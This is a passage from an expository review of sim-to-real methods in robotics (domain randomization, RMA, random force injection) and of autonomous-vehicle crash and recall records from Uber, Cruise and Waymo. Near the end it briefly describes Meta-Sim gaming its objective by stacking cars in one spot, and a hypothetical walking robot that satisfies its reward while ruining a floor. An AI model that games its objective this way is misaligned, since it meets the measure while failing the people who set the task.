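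The next year, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, gave the same kind of hand a harder task and automated the choice of randomization ranges. Training starts in a single simulator fitted to the real hand. The program then repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. The range widens if the policy does well and narrows if it does badly.

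On the block task, a policy trained this way reached a median of 11.5 targets on the real hand, while a policy trained for the same time with manually chosen ranges reached 1. A policy trained for much longer reached 42. On the cube task, a full scramble took 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, and was as hard as solving a scrambled cube. With sensors in the cube measuring its face angles, the best policy completed at least half of this sequence in six of ten runs and all of it in two. With cameras alone, the policy completed half the sequence in two runs and never finished it.

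Akkaya and colleagues then put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had not been trained for any of these conditions, but it still completed several turns and flips in each. The researchers did not count successes, so the tests show that the policy could continue but not how much worse it performed.

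The researchers measured a similar kind of adaptation in simulation. When they disabled a randomly chosen joint in the middle of a run, the policy failed more often at first and then gradually less often, though it never fully recovered. The policy held what it had learned about the altered hand in its memory, since its network weights did not change during the run.

Robustness to one set of differences did not guarantee robustness to others. Akkaya and colleagues reran the 2018 block policy after modifying the hand. Among other changes, they had extended the rubber on the fingertips and changed a pulley in the wrist. The policy's median score fell from 13 to 2. They attribute the drop to changes in the equipment and explain that in 2018 they had tuned the simulator and its randomization by hand to suit the hardware. The engineers had used real tests to decide what the policy should train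 on, even though it never trained on real data.

They had also improved the simulator between the two studies. The old model got wrong how the two end joints of a real finger move together, so they added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger. They report that this and better calibration improved performance significantly. Some of the progress between 2018 and 2019 therefore came from adding a missing mechanism, though the comparison between automatic and hand-chosen ranges used the improved simulator for both.

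### A walking robot that infers the ground from its own motion

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a policy for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. RMA stands for Rapid Motor Adaptation, and the method has three steps:

1. Train a walking policy in simulation and give it a summary of the current conditions. An encoder network compresses 17 values, which describe the load, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground, into eight numbers. The encoder and the policy learn together, so the summary keeps what is useful for walking.
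2. Train a second network to estimate those eight numbers from the robot's movements and commands over the past half second. The simulator supplies the right answers.
3. Run both networks on the real robot, where the 17 values are unknown and the policy uses the estimated summary.

The estimate is possible because the difference between a joint's commanded and actual movement depends on the conditions. For example, a heavily loaded leg rises more slowly than an unloaded one.

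The simulated ground was uneven but rigid. The real robot still walked on sand, mud and dirt without failing in any trial, and it always got through tall vegetation. Indoors, it crossed a memory-foam mattress and uneven foam in all five trials on each, while the manufacturer's controller could not cross the uneven foam. It succeeded in 80 per cent of trials across piles of cement and pebbles on a sideways slope, and in 70 per cent down the stairs of a hiking trail, although it had not trained on stairs.

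Some of the other tests involved quantities that the simulator already had. With its feet wrapped in plastic, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 per cent of runs, but training had included very low friction. It also carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate after training with at most 6 kg. This shows that a policy can work outside its training range, but not that it can cope with a missing feature. The tests on sand and foam are better evidence of that, because no simulated surface gave way under a foot.

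Kumar and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The eight numbers can describe the real conditions incorrectly and still lead the policy to the right action. A foot sinking into sand may slow the leg much as a heavier load or a weaker motor would, and the same harder push may work in all three cases. In simulation, a version that tried to estimate the 17 values succeeded in 56.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 73.5 per cent for the version that estimated the eight-number summary.

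Unlike ordinary domain randomization, the training also gave each step a 0.4 per cent chance of redrawing the conditions, so they changed about once every 250 steps, or 2.5 seconds. The robot therefore had to keep updating its estimate, as it must when it walks from a path onto sand.

The A1 had no camera, and Kumar and colleagues report that it sometimes failed after a sudden drop on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once. The policy could respond to the edge of a step only after a foot had missed the ground. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reliable walking robot needs vision as well.

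### Newer robots on unfamiliar ground

Later systems have extended these results to longer memories and other kinds of robot. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a single walking policy trained with extreme randomization for many kinds of robot. Earlier policies of this type used a few hundred milliseconds of experience, but this one can also use experience from previous attempts, so it can adjust after a fall. The paper reports that the policy adapted to locked or damaged limbs without training on them, and that it controlled several real robots it had not trained on, including the four-legged Go2 and the humanoids G1 and H1.

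In *SSR* (2026), a humanoid with vision walked steadily over perforated metal flooring, a slippery trolley and loose forklift pallets, none of which had appeared in its training. Loose pallets are a harder test than a rough but fixed floor, because they move in response to the robot's steps. The study's success rates come from 20 trials per terrain on laboratory courses, which included a 90 cm gap and a 45 cm platform that the policy had not encountered in training.

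*Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) gives the most detailed counts. Its policy kept a Go2 upright in 18 of 20 sideways pulls of 80 to 100 newtons, while four other controllers managed between 5 and 11. The robot got over a 30 cm obstacle in 17 of 20 attempts with the new policy and failed every time with the other controllers. On slippery tiled stairs, the new policy and the manufacturer's controller both scored 85 out of 85. A simulator with rigid ground can represent pulls, steps and low friction, so these results show how robust a policy can become, but not that it covered an effect the simulator lacked.

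Researchers have still chosen to extend the simulator when the ground has its own motion. *Riding the Wave* (2026) describes a humanoid that balanced and jumped on a trampoline. The surface keeps moving between contacts, and a step in one place changes the support elsewhere. The surface's shape and motion are hidden variables in a simulator with rigid ground, and the researchers added them as a mesh of masses and springs. The real robot did not measure the surface directly and relied on sensors in its own body. The memory-foam mattress that the A1 crossed also gave way, but unlike a trampoline, it does not bounce a robot back up.

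### Random forces instead of random parameters

If randomization works by preparing a policy for disturbances, it may not matter much which parameters produce them. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) tested this idea on three robot-arm tasks in *Crossing the Gap*. In reaching, the tip of the arm had to get within 1 cm of a point above a table. In pushing, the arm had to move a puck to within 3 cm of a target. In sliding, it had to tilt a cardboard plate so that a puck slid to within 2.3 cm of a target without falling off.

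They fitted a simulator's arm parameters to the real arm, then trained policies in four versions of the simulator. The first had no randomization. The second had full domain randomization, varying 56 parameters for reaching and 67 for pushing. The third kept the parameters fixed and applied a new random force to each moving part at every time step, a method called random force injection. The fourth combined the random forces with sensor noise and delays.

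There were three targets for reaching, three for pushing and one for sliding, with seven real runs for each. The table gives the share of successful runs for policies without memory, followed in brackets by the share for policies with memory:

| Training simulator | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 0.19 (0) | 0.19 (0.10) | 0 (0) |
| Full randomization | 0.62 (0.14) | 0.33 (0.33) | 0 (0) |
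| Random forces | 0.86 (0.10) | 0.81 (0.38) | 0.14 (0) |
| Random forces, noise and delays | 0.71 (0.29) | 0.38 (0.14) | 0 (0) |

The policies trained without randomization and without memory had succeeded in every simulated run, so fitting the arm's parameters had left a large gap between the simulator and the real arm. Random forces closed most of that gap for reaching and pushing, although they correspond to no particular property of the arm or the puck. Valassakis and colleagues also tuned the forces in a few hours, while full randomization took several days, including adjustments after tests on the real arm.

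The samples are small. For reaching, random forces succeeded in 18 of 21 runs and full randomization in 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference for pushing, 17 against 7, is harder to attribute to chance. The success rate of 0.14 for sliding is one success in seven runs. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces did no worse than the other methods when there was little time for tuning.

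Policies with memory did worse than policies without it in most of the comparisons, and never did better. This contradicts the OpenAI hand study and the puck experiment of Peng and colleagues, in which memory helped. Poor training partly explains the pushing results, because the policies with memory that trained with randomization or random forces succeeded in only a third of their simulated runs. But in reaching, policies with memory almost always succeeded in simulation and then mostly failed on the real arm. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that episodes of six to eight seconds were too short for the policies to learn about their surroundings, or that the networks needed more tuning. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained the OpenAI hand on about 100 years of simulated experience.

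A method that explicitly estimated the simulator's parameters during each run did worst. It never succeeded at reaching, let the puck fall in every sliding run, and was too dangerous to test fully on the real arm for pushing. It had also failed at reaching and pushing in simulation, so its problems began before the transfer to reality. A related method, which made a few exploratory movements and summarized the results, succeeded in 5% of reaching runs, 38% of pushing runs and no sliding runs. The researchers note that one difficulty, as in ordinary system identification, is that different parameters can produce the same movements.

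### Why a force can replace a parameter

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) makes the success of random forces less surprising. It shows that changing a simulator's physical parameters has the same effect as leaving them alone and adding a torque at the joints.

A single joint is enough to see why. Suppose the simulated joint has an inertia of 1, so its acceleration equals the motor's torque τ. If the real inertia is 1.2, then

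1.2 × acceleration = τ, or equivalently 1 × acceleration = τ − 0.2 × acceleration.

The real joint therefore moves exactly like the simulated one with an extra torque of −0.2 times the acceleration. The same step works for friction, gravity and contact forces, so Cha and colleagues can write the whole effect of a parameter setting ξ as one extra torque, τ_DR(s; ξ), which depends on the state s. Varying ξ produces a set of these torques. If the set includes the torque that would make the simulator match the real robot, the policy in effect trains on the real robot's behaviour.

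A parameter can cover a mechanism that the simulator lacks. Suppose the simulator omits air drag but has a parameter for joint damping, which resists motion in proportion to speed. If drag is also proportional to speed, a higher damping value reproduces it exactly. If drag is 0.1 times the square of the speed, a damping value of 0.15 comes close at moderate speeds. At a speed of 1, drag is 0.10 and the damping force is 0.15, and at a speed of 2 they are 0.40 and 0.30. At a speed of 4, drag is 1.60 but the damping force is only 0.60. Randomizing over a wider range of damping values could cover that speed too, but no single value is right for both slow and fast movements.

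Cha and colleagues widen the set of torques by using neural networks with random weights. The weights are redrawn at the start of each training episode and then stay fixed while the network turns the simulated state into extra torques. The network needs no real data because, unlike a learned correction, it does not imitate the real robot. Its torques also do not cancel out over time, whereas random forces with an average of zero do, so the policy must also cope with errors that persist or that recur whenever the robot moves in a certain way. Cha and colleagues report that this made TOCABI, a 1.8 m, 100 kg humanoid, more robust than earlier methods did, both in simulation and on the real robot.

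The extra torque still depends only on the simulated state, so it has the same difficulty with hidden variables as a learned correction without memory. It acts on the joints, so it can change how the robot moves but not what counts as success.

### When robustness can stand in for a missing effect

In these experiments, the effect missing from the simulator mostly changed how the robot or an object moved, and training had included similar changes in movement. Peng and colleagues tested this by attaching a packet of crisps to the underside of their puck. The packet made the puck more slippery and changed its contact with the table, but the arm still succeeded in 91 per cent of trials, compared with 89 per cent without the packet. Training had included no such packet, but it had varied the puck's friction from 0.1 to 5, so the policy had already practised with both slippery and sticky pucks.

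Training with a similar disturbance helps only if a response learned there also suits the real case. A single cautious action may suit both. Valassakis and colleagues write that a policy without memory does best by taking small actions, so that it can recover from unexpected results. Tiboni and colleagues' hopping robot benefited from training on a spread of masses for much the same reason.

Suppose a robot must choose a walking speed, and each kind of ground has a highest safe speed. In the simulator, these limits range from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s. A policy that cannot tell the grounds apart, and receives a large penalty for falling, will always walk at 0.5 m/s. It will also cross wet leaves safely if their limit is 0.7 m/s, even though the simulator did not include leaves. A policy with memory can instead start slowly, detect how much the robot's feet slip, and speed up where the ground allows.

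Even in this example, the cautious first policy takes three times as long as necessary on ground with a limit of 1.5 m/s. Cautious policies also made less progress in the experiments. In simulation, Kumar and colleagues compared their method with a policy trained for robustness alone, which received no summary of the conditions. This policy, which they call very conservative, succeeded in 62.4 per cent of episodes and travelled 1.13 m on average, against 73.5 per cent and 1.34 m for their method. On the real A1, the walking policy without the second network rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it did not move forward either.

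The trade-off is even sharper in the sliding task of Valassakis and colleagues. The policy without memory, trained with full randomization, kept the puck on the plate in every run but never brought it to the target. The policy trained with random forces dropped the puck in four of seven runs and reached the target once. Which policy is better depends on how much harm dropping the puck would do. A robust policy also takes longer to train. Andrychowicz and colleagues needed about 3 simulated years to learn the block task without randomization and about 100 to reach the same simulated performance with it.

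Neither caution nor adaptation helps when the missing feature calls for an action that training never rewarded. If the walking robot comes to a patch of wet concrete, its feet sink a little, as they would in mud, so a policy with memory may adjust its steps and cross without slipping. It has done well by its reward but ruined the floor. The right action was to go around, and no amount of practice on soft or slippery ground would have taught it that. A less robust robot might have stopped at the edge and done less damage.

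The ambulance is a similar case, except that it does not disturb the car's motion. Training with random forces could make the car steer steadily in a strong wind or on an icy road, but it would not teach the car to pull over. Driving cautiously might make matters worse, since a slow car delays the ambulance longer.

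## What crash investigations and recalls show about driving systems

The car that ignores ambulances is hypothetical, but real driving systems have failed in situations their software did not represent, and official records describe some of these failures in detail. The fullest account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates crashes. Others come from the recall reports that manufacturers must file with the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), when they find a safety defect. For driverless cars, a recall usually means a software update, which the company may install before it files the report.

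Crash investigation and recall records describe a car's driving software, not the simulator that helped to train or test it, so they cannot directly show that the simulator lacked a feature. They can sometimes show whether the software could not distinguish two situations, or distinguished them but responded badly.

### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Uber's software was driving the car at about 45 mph, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software tracked her from then on, but it never predicted that she would walk into the car's lane.

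The NTSB explains how the software made its predictions. It assigned each object to a class: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". Most classes came with a goal, so that the software normally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along it. It then combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object changed class, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new. The woman changed class many times:

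| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Stationary and along the left lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
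| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB says the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. More precisely, the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured movement, but only while it classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did with this woman. The missing goal therefore explains the failure only together with the wrong classes and the discarded positions.

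Discarding the positions that the sensors had recorded created the problem that the four-step argument describes. Speed cannot be calculated from a single position, so just after each change of class, the software represented a woman walking towards the car's lane in the same way as a stationary object in the same place, although the car could safely drive on only if the object was stationary. Keeping the positions might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before the impact, the software had a few earlier positions but still predicted movement along the lane, because it had classified her as a vehicle and then as a bicycle.

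Uber's parameter choices caused other parts of the failure. When the software registered an imminent collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. The software also limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, longer than the time left. It would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften a collision, and raised the rate limit to 20 m/s³, which reduces the time to full braking to 0.35 seconds.

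Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the death. Uber had switched it off, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the encounter with 20 variations in the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Varying speed and angle resembles domain randomization, and it was informative because the simulation already included a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. But Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the result doesn't show how well its system would have recognized the woman at night. Thatcham Research, a British organization, provided better evidence by testing a standard Volvo on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

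Uber also changed its path prediction so that the software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Uber then replayed the crash in simulation with its software from September 2018. This version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. Because the software contained several changes, the replay does not show which were necessary.

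Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally encountered jaywalkers, and operator training covered the hazard. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. The company relied on operators to make up for what the software lacked, but it rarely checked whether they were paying attention. This operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. The agency estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

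### A pedestrian whom the software lost

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of an empty robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m). Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that operated the robotaxi, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes and filed a redacted copy of Exponent's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from that report and a law firm's investigation.

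The robotaxi's software had accurately tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, a Nissan. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi's own impact, its predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either path would cross the robotaxi's, and Exponent found that it did not consider a collision between the Nissan and the pedestrian. It therefore treated a pedestrian about to be thrown out of the next lane as out of the way, just like one standing safely in that lane. The software already had all the variables needed to tell these cases apart, and an engineer could have made it compare the two predicted paths without adding anything to what the car represented. The omission therefore resembles a missing mechanism more than a missing kind of object.

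It is less clear whether this would have prevented the impact. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have stopped in time if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as the woman landed in its lane. The Nissan had hit her about 2.1 seconds earlier. Yet Exponent also writes that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with its calculation. Exponent's conclusion that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, because drivers typically need two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

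The robotaxi stopped after the impact but started moving again within a tenth of a second. To choose a response, its software estimated whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right from the object's tracked position just before contact. By then the woman was mostly hidden from the lidar sensors used for this estimate, with only a raised leg in view, and the track placed her at the side of the car. The software therefore recorded a side collision and chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on the map, so the software did not accept the position and drove on. It stopped again after a slipping wheel put it into a fault mode. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m).

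According to Exponent's report for Cruise, the root cause of the dragging was that the software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact. On this account, the software had the distinction it needed but applied it wrongly. Its failure to classify the woman consistently made no difference at this stage, because after a collision the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

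Koopman gives more weight to what the software did not retain. The robotaxi behaved as if it had "forgotten" a person who had just been hit a few feet away, and its reasoning did not account for a struck pedestrian who disappeared from tracking. He argues that it should not have moved again without approval from a remote human operator. Software can record that someone is unaccounted for without knowing exactly where they are, even if tracking a pedestrian through such an impact is "unrealistic," as Cruise staff had said.

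Both explanations can be correct. A better estimate of the impact's direction would have kept the car still that night. A record of a missing pedestrian might have kept it still in other cases where the estimate was wrong. Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed to the crash, and Koopman classifies the problems as functional insufficiencies, meaning that the system worked as designed but the design was not adequate for the situation.

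Earlier in the same encounter, the software had represented the relevant facts but made a questionable decision. While the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane in the crosswalk, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the way in time. But California law directs drivers to slow down when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to respond to what happened next.

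Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driving systems and says that the fault could recur when a pedestrian is low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise changed the collision-detection software and stated that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. NHTSA's investigation summary repeats this claim and attributes it to Cruise. The recall report does not say whether the update added a new category, such as a person under the car, or only improved the estimate of the impact's direction. We therefore cannot tell from the repair which explanation mattered more.

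### A pole, a chain and a gate

On 21 May 2024, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, drove into a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. The collision injured nobody. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 cars and lists four conditions that had to hold together for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
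2. The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was no other object near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The pole had a damage score, so the software must have detected it. The score presumably estimates how much harm hitting an object would do, so that a car can drive over a plastic bag but avoid a wall. The pole's score was too low, so the fault seems to be a wrong value.

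But the same error can also be a missing distinction, depending on which part of the software one considers. If the planning software received only the score, no change to the planning could have separated a pole from a plastic bag with the same score. The reason for the low score matters too. Engineers may have set it too low for all poles, or a learned classifier may have confused this pole with something soft. The recall report lists the cause only as "not reported".

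The list of conditions suggests how the fault could have gone unnoticed. The recalled software dates back to March 2022, but in many places a hard edge on the map or a neighbouring object would have kept the car away from a pole regardless of the pole's score. Passing many poles safely therefore did not prove that the scores were right. Waymo changed the software's response to poles and added the missing edges to its maps. All the cars had both changes by 6 June, four days before the company submitted the report. The map already had a category for hard edges, but it had no entry for one in the Phoenix alley. Cruise's mislabelled lane edge was a similar error.

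Waymo's cars also ran into chains and gates. According to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, the company knew of 16 such collisions between 2022 and late 2024, none of which caused injuries. Federal investigators opened a probe in 2024, and Waymo issued a recall in May 2025. The recall covered 1,212 cars, all of which had the new software by 26 December 2024 (NHTSA, 2025). It applied to every software version released before 7 November 2024, including those that already contained the repair for poles, so that repair was evidently not enough for chains and gates.

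Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* again lists the cause as "not reported". The lidar may have missed a thin chain, which would be a sensor limit. The software may have had no class for barriers with open space above and below, which would be a missing distinction. Or the software may have detected the gates but given them too low a damage score, as it did with the pole. Sixteen collisions over more than two years point to a systematic fault, but they do not show which of these it was.

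### School buses, floods and road works

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed on 10 December 2025, describes cars that stopped or began to stop for such a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo installed new software in all the affected cars.

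The software must have represented the stopped bus in some way, because the cars responded to it. It may have failed to keep detecting the lights once the cars had stopped, or a rule may have let the cars move too early. The recall report also mentions features designed to keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, a term that would normally include ambulances. If such a feature made a car move off, the software had the categories it needed but the rules for them conflicted, which is different from missing a distinction or simply having a wrong value. In that case, adding ambulances to a driving system could also create new errors unless engineers work out how the new rule combines with the old ones.

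Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on 6 May 2026, concerns flooded roads. On faster roads, a car that detected a lane with possibly impassable water might slow down without stopping, and could then lose control. Waymo gave all the affected cars an interim remedy. The software may have lacked an estimate of the water's depth, rather than giving too little weight to a hazard it had detected. A shallow puddle and a deep flood can look alike from above, and slowing down without stopping is a reasonable response only to the puddle.

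An invented example shows that both explanations can apply at once. Suppose stopping on a fast road carries a penalty of 1, because another car may hit the stopped car from behind, while driving on slowly carries no penalty in shallow water and a penalty of 50 in deep water. If the software estimates a 1 per cent chance of deep water, driving on has an expected penalty of 0.5 and seems better than stopping. If the real chance is 5 per cent, the average penalty for driving on is 2.5, and the car should stop. Correcting the probability would reduce the average penalty from 2.5 to 1. A car that could also measure the depth would stop only for deep water, which would reduce the average to 0.05, so most of the penalty left after the correction comes from the missing variable.

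Waymo's account of a fault with road works allows for both kinds of error. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June 2026, says that a car may enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed. The report attributes this to the car putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" not recognizing the zone. If the car recognizes the zone but swerves into it to avoid something else, it has weighed two known hazards wrongly, whereas if it does not recognize the zone, it lacks the distinction between a construction zone and open road, at least at that moment. The version filed on 2 July keeps the "and/or".

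Three of these five Waymo recalls describe cars that detected the pole, the bus or the water but responded wrongly. This counts against the idea that driving systems fail mainly because they have no category for what is in front of them. But a system can detect an object without representing the property that should determine its response, such as the hardness of a pole or the depth of water. The recall reports are too brief to show how often such a property was missing.

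### What the records leave out

Companies build driving systems from recorded drives, hand-written rules and learned models as well as simulation, so an omission in the driving software may have had nothing to do with the simulator. For example, Uber's engineers could have simulated jaywalkers and still written prediction software that assigned them no goal. Public records rarely disclose what the simulators contained. None of these cases tests domain randomization or system identification, because none includes a comparison between a system trained with the method and one trained without it.

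When simulation appears in these records, it mostly comes after the failure. Uber and Volvo simulated a crash after it happened. Cruise reviewed past drives and ran extensive simulations to find out how often its fault might recur, but only after the San Francisco crash had shown what to look for. Such simulations can help check a repair, but they provide little evidence about whether the same engineers would have anticipated the situation.

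The companies also write much of the record themselves. Manufacturers write the recall reports, and two of Waymo's give no cause. Exponent worked for Cruise, relied on Cruise's data and could not guarantee that the data were complete. The public copy of its report has many passages blacked out, including much of the description of how the software chose its response to a collision. The law firm's investigation, which Cruise published with Exponent's report, found that company representatives did not point out the dragging when they first met regulators the day after the crash. They had intended to show it with a video, but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. The NTSB's account of Tempe is more independent, though it too relied on data from Uber.

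Failures that do not end in a crash seldom enter the public record. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, according to the NTSB. In 33, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, the test car struck a bent bollard that leaned into its lane. None involved a test car hitting a pedestrian, so anyone who studied only these incidents would have seen no sign of the problem with jaywalkers, even though operators had encountered jaywalkers on the road.

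A record with no collisions is even less reassuring when the situations that cause them are rare. Cruise estimated that a collision caused by its fault, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If such collisions are independent, a fleet that drives 10 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of seeing none at the higher rate and a 90 per cent chance at the lower rate. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, it would need to drive about 30 million miles at the higher rate and 300 million at the lower rate.

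The number of recalls is a poor measure of how often a company's cars fail. In May 2025, Waymo had more than 1,500 vehicles on the road and provided over 250,000 paid rides a week, according to Carrier Management. A fleet of that size meets more unusual situations than a small test fleet, so its operator may file more recalls even if its software is better.

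## Adding objects and events to driving simulators

Once a company knows that its cars mishandle jaywalkers or flooded roads, its engineers can add such scenes to the simulator. Randomization might help before the cars fail, because it can vary which objects appear on a simulated street as well as how slippery the road is. A wide enough range of objects might include one that the car would otherwise have mishandled.

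### Shuffling a catalogue

*Meta-Sim* (Kar, Prakash et al., 2019) distinguishes two gaps between simulated and real images. The appearance gap is a difference in how things look, such as their textures, while the content gap is a difference in what the scene contains, including the types of object and their layout. For example, simulated streets modelled on Karlsruhe would match Tokyo poorly even if every image looked like a photograph, because Tokyo has heavier traffic and more high-rise buildings.

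Early work on randomized images concentrated on appearance. *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018) describes a network that learned to find objects in photographs from deliberately unrealistic simulated images, and proposes more object models and more scene structure as next steps. Some of the same researchers then added the structure. Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, had a program build each street as follows:

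1. Choose one of about 20 scenarios, such as a rural two-lane road or an urban six-lane road with a grassy median.
2. Draw the curves of the road, the time of day, the clouds and the camera angle.
3. Lay out the lanes, pavements and verges side by side.
4. Put vehicles in the lanes, pedestrians and cyclists on the pavements, and buildings and signs beside the road.

They trained a car detector on 25,000 of these images and tested it on KITTI, a set of 7,500 labelled photographs taken from a car in Karlsruhe. The scores are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls if the detector misses cars or detects cars that are not there. The harder categories add cars that are smaller or partly out of sight.

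| Training images | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomization | 56.7 | 38.8 | 24.0 |
| Scenes from a computer game | 68.0 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Virtual copy of KITTI streets | 70.3 | 53.6 | 39.9 |
| Structured randomization | 77.3 | 65.6 | 52.2 |

Adding structure more than doubled the score of plain randomization in the hard category, because a distant car fills so few pixels that the detector needs the surrounding road to recognize it. On a subset of the test images, a detector trained on 6,000 other KITTI photographs still did much better, scoring 88.8 in the hard category compared with 52.5 for structured randomization. A detector trained on real photographs from a different collection scored only 45.6, so real data can also be a poor match for the test images.

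Drawing more scenes from the same program soon stopped helping. The hard score rose from 43.7 with 1,000 images to 51.9 with 10,000, but was 51.6 with 100,000. Missing objects may explain only part of the remaining gap, since appearance also mattered. When Prakash and colleagues removed features of the program one at a time, removing random colour saturation made the largest difference.

The program chose from 74 car models, 13 trucks, 5 bicycles, 20 pedestrians, 100 road signs, and various buildings, trees and street furniture. The published list includes no emergency vehicles. A row of ten cars drawn from the 74 models, with repeats allowed, has about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible combinations, none of which includes an ambulance.

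Varying the contents of a scene goes further than varying friction, because the objects are part of the simulator's state. The policy practices in situations that the simulator could always represent but might rarely have produced, such as a line of cars partly hidden behind a truck. But the four-step argument still applies, because drawing at random from the catalogue never adds anything new to the catalogue.

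Realistic placement can even remove situations from a simulator. A program that puts every pedestrian on a pavement will never generate one crossing the middle of the road, as the woman in Tempe did, although it includes both pedestrians and roads. Prakash and colleagues saw a milder effect when they kept every simulated vehicle within a lane, which made their detector worse at finding parked cars and cars on side streets.

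### Fitting the contents of a scene

Meta-Sim does for the layout of a scene roughly what system identification does for masses and friction. Kar and colleagues start with a simplified version of the street-building program. It describes each scene by its objects V, the links E between them (a car belongs to a lane, for example) and their attributes A, such as position and heading. A neural network G then changes the attributes:

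(V, E, A) → (V, E, G(A))

A graphics engine draws the changed scenes, and training adjusts G until the images statistically resemble real ones. A later stage adjusts G so that a car detector trained on the simulated images does better on 100 labelled photographs.

In a simple test with handwritten digits, the target images showed every digit turned by 90 degrees. A network trained on upright digits classified 14.8 per cent of them correctly. Meta-Sim found the rotation, and accuracy rose to 99.5 per cent. The gains on KITTI were much smaller. Average precision rose from 63.7 to 66.7 in the easy category and from 62.2 to 66.2 in the hard one. (Kar and colleagues accepted looser boxes around the cars than Prakash and colleagues did, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.)

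Kar and colleagues also passed the images through a network that makes them look more like photographs. Meta-Sim's layouts still raised the score from 71.1 to 77.5 in the easy category and from 65.3 to 68.2 in the hard one, but the score fell from 75.5 to 75.1 in the moderate one. The researchers take these results as confirmation that content matters separately from appearance, and two of the three comparisons support that claim.

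Because V and E stay fixed, Meta-Sim can move a car but cannot remove it or turn it into a bus. On some crowded streets it placed two cars in the same spot, so only one was visible. Kar and colleagues call this cheating. DROPO similarly made up for a torso that was too light by adding mass to other parts of the robot.

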